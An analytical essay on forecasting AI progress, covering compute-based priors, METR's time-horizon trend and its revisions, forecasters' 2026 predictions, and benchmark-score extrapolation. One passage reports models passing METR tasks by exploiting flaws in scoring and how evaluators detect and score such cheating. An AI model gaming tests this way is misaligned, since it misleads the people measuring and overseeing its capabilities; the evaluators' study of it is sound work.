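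The date is still ten years away, so the forecast has no result yet. Five more years without AGI, from 2021 to 2025, lower the one-trial-a-year figure from 4.2% to 2.9%. The formula doesn't take into account that language models learned to write software during those years. It was meant only as a starting point, to be combined with other evidence, and quoting 8% as a forecast leaves that evidence out.

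### The case against extrapolating present abilities

A measured trend reflects such news, but only about abilities that someone already thought to measure. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the better guide to the pace of progress on tasks AI models can already do a little. He objects to using it for tasks they can't do at all, which he expects to provide most of AI's future economic value.

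His evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would resemble present AI. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne tied automation to whether a programmer could write down rules for a task, just as deep learning was removing the need for rules. Later in the decade, when most AI systems classified and predicted, economists came to think of AI as a technology for cheap prediction, but models that write and draw followed. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, listing what AI could and couldn't do, has no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

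Erdil's main example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect about 20% of tasks, and automating 23% of those would be profitable, so 4.6% of all tasks would be automated. Automation cuts the cost of these tasks by about 15%, which is equivalent to a productivity gain of 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%. Erdil calls this reasonable if AI only means better versions of today's language models. The weak point is the 20% figure, which reflects what the models of 2023 could do and which Acemoglu held fixed for a decade. If the share rose to 60%, the estimate would triple.

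This is a strong argument against freezing the list of tasks, but a weaker one against the trends most AI forecasters now use. None of the failed forecasts Erdil cites extended a measured curve of general capability such as the time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extrapolation can still miss abilities that no benchmark measures, or on which all models score close to zero. Erdil mentions robotics and remote office work, where a straight line through today's scores might put success decades or even centuries away.

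For tasks without a capability trend, Erdil would reason from the brain, as Cotra did. A brain runs on about 10^15 FLOP per second and learns from one lifetime of data, using about 10^24 FLOP in total. By early 2025 AI developers could match the brain's compute and data on most tasks, so what they lacked was a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil estimates how much compute it would take to find one. His upper limit is 10^45 FLOP, a physical bound on the useful computation that evolution could have done. His lower limit is the compute humanity has already used, between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. He spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten in between.

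If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 powers of ten, so the chance of success is 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The number depends heavily on where the range begins and ends. Starting from 10^26 instead of 10^30 gives 16%. Replacing the upper limit with Cotra's 10^41 for evolution gives 27%, and someone who thought 10^35 would surely be enough would get 60%. The argument gives no strong reason to prefer any one of these limits.

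Failure changes the forecasts from Erdil's prior and Davidson's in opposite directions. Erdil's prior is spread evenly over a range of powers of ten, so if three more pass without success, the chance of success in the next three rises from 20% to 25%, because less of the range is left. Under Davidson's rule, each failure makes success on the next trial less likely. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance, and AI's lack of success so far cannot settle which is right.

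Older brain-based forecasts were similarly imprecise. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil, also in 1999, combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, and predicted 2029. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits the approach with a surprisingly good track record, since these dates look better today than what most contemporaries would probably have said. That may be so, but the 2010 prediction was wrong, and the other two dates haven't arrived.

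Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends using the method for the more modest purpose of bounding timelines. This seems the right way to read such forecasts. Cotra's anchors gave good reason in 2020 to take transformative AI this century seriously, when benchmarks could hardly support any date. But the anchors could not distinguish 2035 from 2055, which a planner would usually need to do.

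The most uncertain step is still estimating how much compute transformative AI requires. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* keeps much of the structure that Cotra and Davidson built but replaces the brain-based estimate with one made by extending METR's time horizon trend.

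## METR's straight-line extrapolation of task length

Most of these forecasters extend the trend from METR's March 2025 study. Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale to compare models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. No single benchmark covers that range, but the time humans take to complete tasks can cover it, provided that someone builds tasks of every length and finds people to do them.

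### How METR built the line

The study used 170 tasks. These five give an idea of the range.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples |
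| 8 hours | Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold gain |

Most of the longer tasks (97) came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take a person one minute to about 30 hours. Another seven, all eight hours long, came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning. METR wrote the remaining 66, which take 1 to 30 seconds, because even a one-minute task is too long to measure models from before 2023. The early part of the line therefore depends on questions such as the one about file names, while the recent part depends on real programming.

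To time the tasks, METR collected more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. The people knew the field but not the particular project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors.

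Kwa and colleagues ran 13 models on the tasks and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their 50% horizons against release date. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. By the end of 2025, with more models measured on the same tasks, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223 days.

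When Kwa and colleagues excluded the very short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate. Growth was also exponential, but faster, on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems with estimated human times. They suspected that those estimates were too low for the easy problems, which would widen the gap in estimated time between easy and hard problems and make the same progress count as more doublings.

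By extending the line, Kwa and colleagues estimate that AI will be able to do tasks that take a person one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A rough calculation gives a date within that range. Going from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, which at seven months each is 52 months from February 2025, or mid-2029. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the date would be only 3.3 doublings later, or a little under two years.

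METR warned in the study's abstract that growth in task length might already have sped up in 2024. The study covered 13 models released over six years, and only a handful were recent enough to be evidence either way.

### How much the window matters

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, a little over eleven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table starts from 60 minutes, METR's revised measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and applies three doubling times. The doubling time in the top row, 207 days, is close to the study's seven months. METR's later long-run figure of 196 days would give almost the same forecast, 3.4 hours. The other two doubling times in the table are METR's fits from January 2026.

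| Data behind the rate | Doubling time | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 3.2 hours | May 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.2 hours | October 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 15 hours | December 2026 |

METR measured 11 hours and 59 minutes. The shortest window came closest, but this is not a clean test. Nobody had the 89-day rate in February 2025, because METR fitted it to models released up to November 2025. The fit therefore used data from about nine of the eleven months it appears to predict.

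The seven-month line, available from March 2025, can be tested fairly on the models that followed. On the original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes. Doubling every 207 days from there gives 97 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 140 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. METR measured 138 and 289 minutes. Both forecasts were too low, but each was inside METR's interval for the model (68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, 110 to 1,268 for Opus 4.5), so neither miss looked alarming by itself. The forecast for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 3.2 hours, below the 5-hour lower bound of METR's interval.

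The seven-month line was still more accurate than at least one argument for abandoning it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in August 2025 on reasons he had found fairly compelling for expecting very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and he had thought this might bring an 8-hour horizon by August. That horizon would have been three and a half times GPT-5's actual result, whereas the line was too low by a factor of 1.4.

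His post also illustrates how unstable estimates from short windows are. He put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025 so far, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. A few months later, METR included newer models and estimated a doubling time of 109 days on the same tasks for models released since the start of 2024.

### What moved besides progress

METR's January 2026 revision changed the doubling times again, this time mostly by changing the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, bringing the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring. The revision also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

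The new task set lowered the time horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimate for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The doubling time calculated from those two models alone fell from 188 days to 148, although neither model had changed. For all models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those since 2024 from 109 to 89. The old and new fits use slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the doubling times likely fell because the added tasks, which it chose without a rigid rule, have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

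METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the same tasks, the change raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered the estimate for o3 from 94 to 78. METR attributes only a small share of the January changes to the software. It never remeasured GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the series since 2019 combines old measurements with new ones.

The March 2026 correction fixed a problem in METR's curve fitting. The program had included a penalty on β, the steepness of the success curve, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the newest models' horizons. METR reported that removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about one month of progress at one doubling every 89 days. That is noticeable in a model's score but small in a forecast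 several years long.

Even without a mistake, the choice of curve affects the estimated horizons. METR refitted its data with about ten alternatives, and the reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness, β, for each model adds more noise than information. The ratio of 50% to 80% horizons had also grown under the original method. In the 2025 study, 50% horizons were roughly five times as long as 80% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of almost eleven.

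After the January revision, METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had estimated times for the other 26. Where METR had both estimates and measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Single human attempts weren't much more accurate, at a factor of three. These errors also bias the top of the scale, because the tasks listed as longest will include many overestimates. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

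If all the human times are off by the same factor, the slope of the line doesn't change, so neither does the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.

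An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, though checking this requires data METR hasn't published. If they did, the recorded times would be shorter than an ordinary expert would need, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart indicates. Overestimating the time needed for long tasks would have the opposite effect, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

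METR also has to decide how to treat cheating, a choice that has little to do with statistics. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR uses software and language models to search for such attempts, and several people then review them and decide the scores. METR got three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the cheating.

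In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which five succeed honestly, two succeed by cheating and three fail. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 50% and the horizon is 16 hours. Excluding the two cheating attempts raises the success rate to 62.5%, and counting them as successes raises it to 70%. With β fixed at 1, the horizon becomes 27 or 37 hours, respectively. Because there are few attempts at long tasks, a handful of disputed ones could shift the estimated horizon more than several months of progress would.

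### Where the old tasks ran out

Estimating a model's time horizon requires both tasks it can do and tasks it can't. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and none in the revised set took more than 30 hours. As models approached that limit, the failures that constrain the upper end of the estimate became rare.

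Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. That range spans 3.7 doublings, equal to eleven months of progress at the 89-day rate and more than two years at the 207-day rate. METR's David Rein wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. That seems right for Opus 4.6 alone, but the evidence for faster growth since 2024 doesn't depend on that one point, because METR had fitted the 89-day rate before Opus 4.6 came out.

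A few tasks accounted for much of Opus 4.6's measured horizon. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while those of most other models changed by 5% to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and it made large gains on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and METR thinks the successes are probably genuine. METR also thinks that, with so few long tasks, a model that happens to be good at one type can gain several hours.

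In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. From then on, the chart could still show that a model was very capable, but not how fast the best models were improving. The slope of a line fitted through points near the limit would reflect the shortage of long tasks as well as the models' progress.

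### The update of November 2026

METR resumed the series on 20 November 2026 with a new set of tasks, TH2, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that other new tasks are more open-ended, and that models did worse on work that required judgement.

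Task length was still growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is a speed-up compared with some earlier estimates but not others. It is nearly twice as fast as the seven months found in the 2025 study. Both articles say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which would make the change slight, but that figure is closer to what later fits to recent models gave. Growth is slightly slower than in the January 2026 estimate, which had a doubling time of 89 days, since 3.6 months is about 110 days. A change of tasks could account for a difference of that size, as it did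 in the January revision, which moved the same figure from 109 days to 89.

GPT-6 Astra also allows a fairer comparison of the windows than Opus 4.6 did, because OpenAI released it in September 2026, more than seven months after METR published its January fits. The forecasts below start from 320 minutes, METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in those fits.

| Window | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
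|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours |

If a working week is 40 hours, the shortest window again gave the most accurate forecast, this time for a model that was not in its data. The March correction would lower the starting point and all three forecasts by up to a fifth, which doesn't change their ranking. The comparison also spans two sets of tasks, and a new set can easily move a horizon by half, as it did for GPT-5. That is enough to explain the gap between 48 hours and 40, but probably not the gap between 14 and 40. One success doesn't make short windows better in general. They do well when the rate has recently changed and the new rate lasts, and a forecaster in January could not have known that it would last.

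For a year and a half after the last model in the 2025 fit, the horizon kept growing roughly exponentially, as the line predicted, but faster. Doubling every 207 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have reached only 6.4 hours by September 2026, about a sixth of the reported value. Whether the tasks resemble real work is a separate question, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart greatly overstates what models can do in actual research.

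A working month of 167 hours is about four times as long as a working week, or two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would go from week-long to month-long tasks by around April 2027, more than a year before the early end of the range that METR gave in 2025. This would be difficult to confirm, because METR's estimate of a single task's length could easily be wrong by a factor of four, enough to confuse a week with a month. Averaging over many tasks reduces that error only if the estimates don't all err in the same direction.

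## Human adjustments to the trend in predictions for 2026

When two estimation windows give different rates, a forecaster can extrapolate from one and then adjust the result by judgement. Ajeya Cotra did this on 14 January 2026, in forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the longest reported by 31 December was 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40, though she doubted that METR could measure a horizon that long.

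### From 20 hours to 24

Cotra explained her arithmetic in the March footnotes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She had started from five hours and applied a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours. METR's long-run doubling time of 212 days would have given 16.4. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, but didn't calculate what the faster rate would give. METR's estimate for the period since 2024, a doubling every 118 days, would have given 43 hours.

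She also started counting growth late, from the beginning of January, although the model with the five-hour horizon was released on 24 November. The table gives the forecast for the end of 2026 from each date.

| Rate extended | Doubling time | Counted from 1 January | Counted from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16.4 hours | 19 hours |
| Rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours | 23 hours |
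| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

With the right starting date, the rule of thumb alone gives 23 hours, so her allowance for faster growth was really about one hour.

Even the four hours Cotra thought she was adding are only a 20% increase, or about a quarter of a doubling. METR wrote in its note on the limits of time horizons that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR changed its tasks, which alone raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%.

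Her range was also too narrow given what she believed. She writes that she took the 118-day rate "pretty seriously" at the time, but extrapolating it would have put the horizon above her 80th percentile. In March she concluded that her median, and especially her 80th percentile, should have been higher from the start.

She barely adjusted the trend for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she forecast 169.

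### The revision in March

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. The increase was already more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected by the end of the year. Because METR's interval was so wide, she didn't take the number literally and gave more weight to the individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set with an estimated length of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once, including four that it solved on all six attempts. AI agents had also written a flawed C compiler, a project that would take a person weeks or months.

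Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on the kind of software tasks METR uses, if anyone could measure it. She gave no formula, but her new forecast was close to an extrapolation of the trend from 2025 alone. Growing from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours at the end of December takes a doubling about every three and a half months, which is the rate she gives for 2025.

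Cotra also had a structural prior that long tasks are easier to divide, which pointed to faster growth. Several people can't usefully share fixing one bug, but they can share a month-long project by writing a plan and giving each person a part. If AI agents could do the same, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Its horizon, measured in the time one person would need, would then grow superexponentially. Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, suggested that the time a large team needs might be a better measure of difficulty. Cotra thought the division of labour probably wouldn't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

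If the working-week horizon reported in November means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the result equals her 80th percentile. Her March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5, although one more doubling before the end of the year would bring the horizon to 80 hours. Both comparisons are inexact because METR had changed its tasks again by November.

### Other forecasts of the same number

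Cotra was not unusually cautious in January. On 1 February, days before Opus 4.6 came out, traders in Manifold's play-money prediction market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 53% chance of a horizon above 20 hours, 34% above 24 and 14% above 40.

A comment on the market describes a rough poll of METR staff. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second, and about half of them were technical researchers. The forecasts were conditional on METR still reporting a comparable figure, which respondents thought was about 60% likely.

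Interpolating between those two probabilities gives a median of about 22 hours, close to Cotra's. But the staff seem to have answered when the best published horizon was still 2 hours 42 minutes. Doubling that every seven months, the long-run trend, gives about 10 hours after thirteen months, less than half the staff's median. Their forecast implied roughly eightfold growth, which would have given 39 hours if applied to Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes. So the staff's adjustment to the trend was much larger than Cotra's, even though their forecasts were similar.

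### The expert panel of April and May 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In one question, respondents forecast the longest 80% horizon that AI would reach by the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours.

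The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, which is 2.27 times the starting value, or 1.18 doublings. There are 8.4 months between 20 April and the end of the year, so the implied doubling time is 8.4 / 1.18, or 7.1 months. This almost exactly matches METR's long-run trend from 2025.

| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median date for 8-hour tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
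| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The last column shows that the experts expected growth to slow well below that trend. At one doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours becomes 8 hours in September 2027. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the end of 2030 takes only one doubling every three years or so. (The medians come from separate questions, and needn't describe any one person's view.)

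On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median, and the experts' forecast was only 10% higher, with almost eight months left. The 1.5-hour figure was out of date in the same way as Cotra's starting point, because it described a model already released when newer ones had yet to be measured. METR's January rates would have given much higher forecasts, 5.8 hours with a doubling time of 131 days and 11 hours with one of 89 days, though METR fitted those rates to 50% horizons.

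The final error may be smaller than it looked in May. If METR's 50% horizons are still five to eleven times as long as its 80% horizons, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 3.6 to 8 hours.

The institute had criticised its own panel before. In a survey of November and December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and that experts' and superforecasters' forecasts had also been too low on three older benchmarks. The new example is weaker than the percentages suggest because, as a reader pointed out in a comment, the set had 15 problems.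 GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts had expected about two in 2026.

### Evidence from sales forecasts

A handful of AI forecasts can't show whether adjusting forecasts by judgement generally helps, but companies adjust sales forecasts this way thousands of times a month. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from a drug maker, a food maker, a household products maker and a retailer. At each company, software extrapolated a product's past sales to produce a forecast, which staff then reviewed and could change. The researchers compared the forecasts before and after the change with actual sales in the following month, or the following week for the retailer.

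On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), reports these results for the three manufacturers.

| Adjustment | Number | Average error before | Average error after | In the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |

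Together, the adjustments produced an average gain of 3.6 percentage points, all from the downward ones. The upward adjustments reduced the median error from 20.2% to 17.6%, so their poor average result came mostly from a minority of very bad ones.

Larger adjustments tended to help more, and small ones often made forecasts worse. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that people make large changes only when they have reliable information, such as news of a planned promotion, because large changes take nerve. Small changes were often tweaks, or hedges by people who didn't trust their information. They think the upward changes failed because forecasters were optimistic about sales.

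The retailer's upward adjustments doubled the average error, partly because its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand and calling that a forecast.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a larger analysis, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. It confirms the difference between upward and downward adjustments but is less favourable to adjustment overall. Adjustments typically helped for only just over half of the products, and there was little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked.

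These results are not a reason for AI forecasters to avoid upward adjustments. Sales forecasters are prone to optimism about promotions because their colleagues want to sell things, and a forecast of METR's chart has no obvious equivalent of that bias. Cotra's adjustment was in the right direction but too small, and such an adjustment always improves on the baseline. Sales forecasters also looked one period ahead and soon learned the result, while Cotra was forecasting more than two doublings over a year.

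The finding about size seems more relevant. Cotra raised her forecast by 20%, almost exactly the manufacturers' median upward change, because the evidence for faster growth was ambiguous. Fildes and Goodwin describe this kind of hedge. But large adjustments worked in their study because people had good reasons for them, so a bigger change without a better reason would not have the same advantage.

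The 2006 paper also cites experiments in which people who extended a series by eye tended to flatten its trend, whether it was rising or falling. The expert panel's date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks fits that pattern, although some of the experts may have had specific reasons to expect a slowdown.

### Too small an adjustment or the wrong baseline

Cotra blames her baseline, and thinks she would have done better to forecast the next year from the previous year alone than from the previous seven. It is equally possible that her baseline was reasonable and she adjusted it too little. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single forecast, because doubling a baseline of 20 hours gives nearly the same result as leaving a baseline of 43 hours unadjusted.

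The two explanations lead to different advice. If the baseline was the problem, forecasters should use shorter windows and may not need judgement. If the adjustment was too small, they should keep the long window and adjust more when they see signs of change. Fildes and Goodwin give a reason to be careful with shorter windows. Staff at one company they studied never used sales data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different", but hadn't tested whether this was true. Some forecasts used only the last six months. Cotra had better grounds for a short window because METR had estimated a faster rate since 2024, but that estimate was based on few models.

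More forecasts from the same people could help distinguish between the explanations. An error in the growth rate makes forecasts worse the further ahead they are, while a missing one-off correction makes them all wrong by the same factor. The expert panel's written reasons might also help, since a median close to the seven-month trend could come from people who extended that trend or from people who saw the faster one and adjusted it downward.

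The forecasts for 2026 don't provide much independent evidence. Cotra, the METR staff, the Manifold traders and the expert panel were all forecasting the same series, and two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, made most of their forecasts look too low. The forecasters had also seen the same chart, so their errors were likely to be similar.

The results for 2025 were different. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected human-level AI fairly soon. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, including RE-Bench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They were somewhat low on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts hadn't extended the existing trend. Cotra came third, though she was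 too optimistic on nearly every benchmark. Forecasters who lowered their 2026 predictions because of such errors would have been less accurate.

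## Predicting benchmark scores from features of the model

Some forecasters predict a model's benchmark score from facts about the model, such as how much computation was used to train it or how it scored on other tests. They do this because a line fitted to release dates can't explain why one model outperforms another released in the same month.

Researchers were already extrapolating benchmark scores from training compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) added a general measure of ability, calculated from models' scores on standard tests. Fitting a scaling law, which relates performance to training compute, normally requires training a series of models. Ruan and colleagues instead collected benchmark scores for 77 existing models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built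 in the same way. They calculated the weighted average of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. This average, the first principal component (PC-1), accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though the same compute produced different levels of ability in different families. They then used an S-curve to relate such components to performance on harder tasks. Fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, the curve closely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, meaning a model that uses tools and acts over many steps.

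### From release date to ability to score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used the idea to forecast the best score at a given date. Their first step is a straight line, fitted only to models that were the best so far when they came out:

ability = a + b × release date

The second step is a sigmoid that converts ability into a score. They fitted it to all models, including weak ones:

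score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c × ability + d)))

Suppose ability rises by 100 points a year and every 100 points multiply the odds of solving a task by e, or about 2.7. If the best model scores 50% on a benchmark today, the top score will reach 73% in one year, 88% in two and 95% in three. Extending the first year's gain in a straight line would give 96% after two years and 119% after three.

Pimpale and colleagues measured ability by either PC-1 or Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings have no ceiling and exist for almost every leading model, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models on the site. Training compute can replace the release date as the input. The simplest versions leave out ability and predict the score directly from the input.

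They tested all six combinations on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They sorted the models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, for the best models in each period.

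| Measure of ability | Error from training compute | Error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date predicted scores better than compute in both two-step versions, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which predicts a model's ability, measured by Elo, from its release date and then predicts its benchmark score from its Elo. They chose it because companies rarely publish the training compute of their best models and many models lack the scores needed for PC-1.

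The backtest is weak evidence for forecasts almost a year ahead. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, each contained few leading models, and none of the six benchmarks tested agents.

### The forecasts for January 2026

An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Using these to get the best performance from a model is called elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts, one from 17 models in their simple scaffold and one that added the best public results.

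The table compares them with the survey of 421 people discussed earlier and with the best scores at the end of 2025, both from Epoch AI. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code a model starts from, and a score of 1 matches that of human experts.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffold | Survey median | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
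| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

For the best scaffolds, the formula's prediction was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Its typical error in the backtest was 9.5 points. Survey respondents made nearly the same two errors. On RE-Bench the formula's prediction was far too low, although the actual score covers only five of the seven problems. The RE-Bench prediction was based on scores from just eight models, which METR had put little effort into eliciting. The most optimistic respondents tended to expect reasoning models to do especially well on such problems, a structural prior that the formula left out.

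The forecast for simple scaffolds was further off. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports results for nearly every model in the same minimal scaffold, which offers only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, scored 76.4%, which was 22 points above the forecast. The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds, forecast at 33 points, had shrunk to less than 5. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models, which plan and check their own work. Planning and checking were probably much of what elaborate scaffolds had added.

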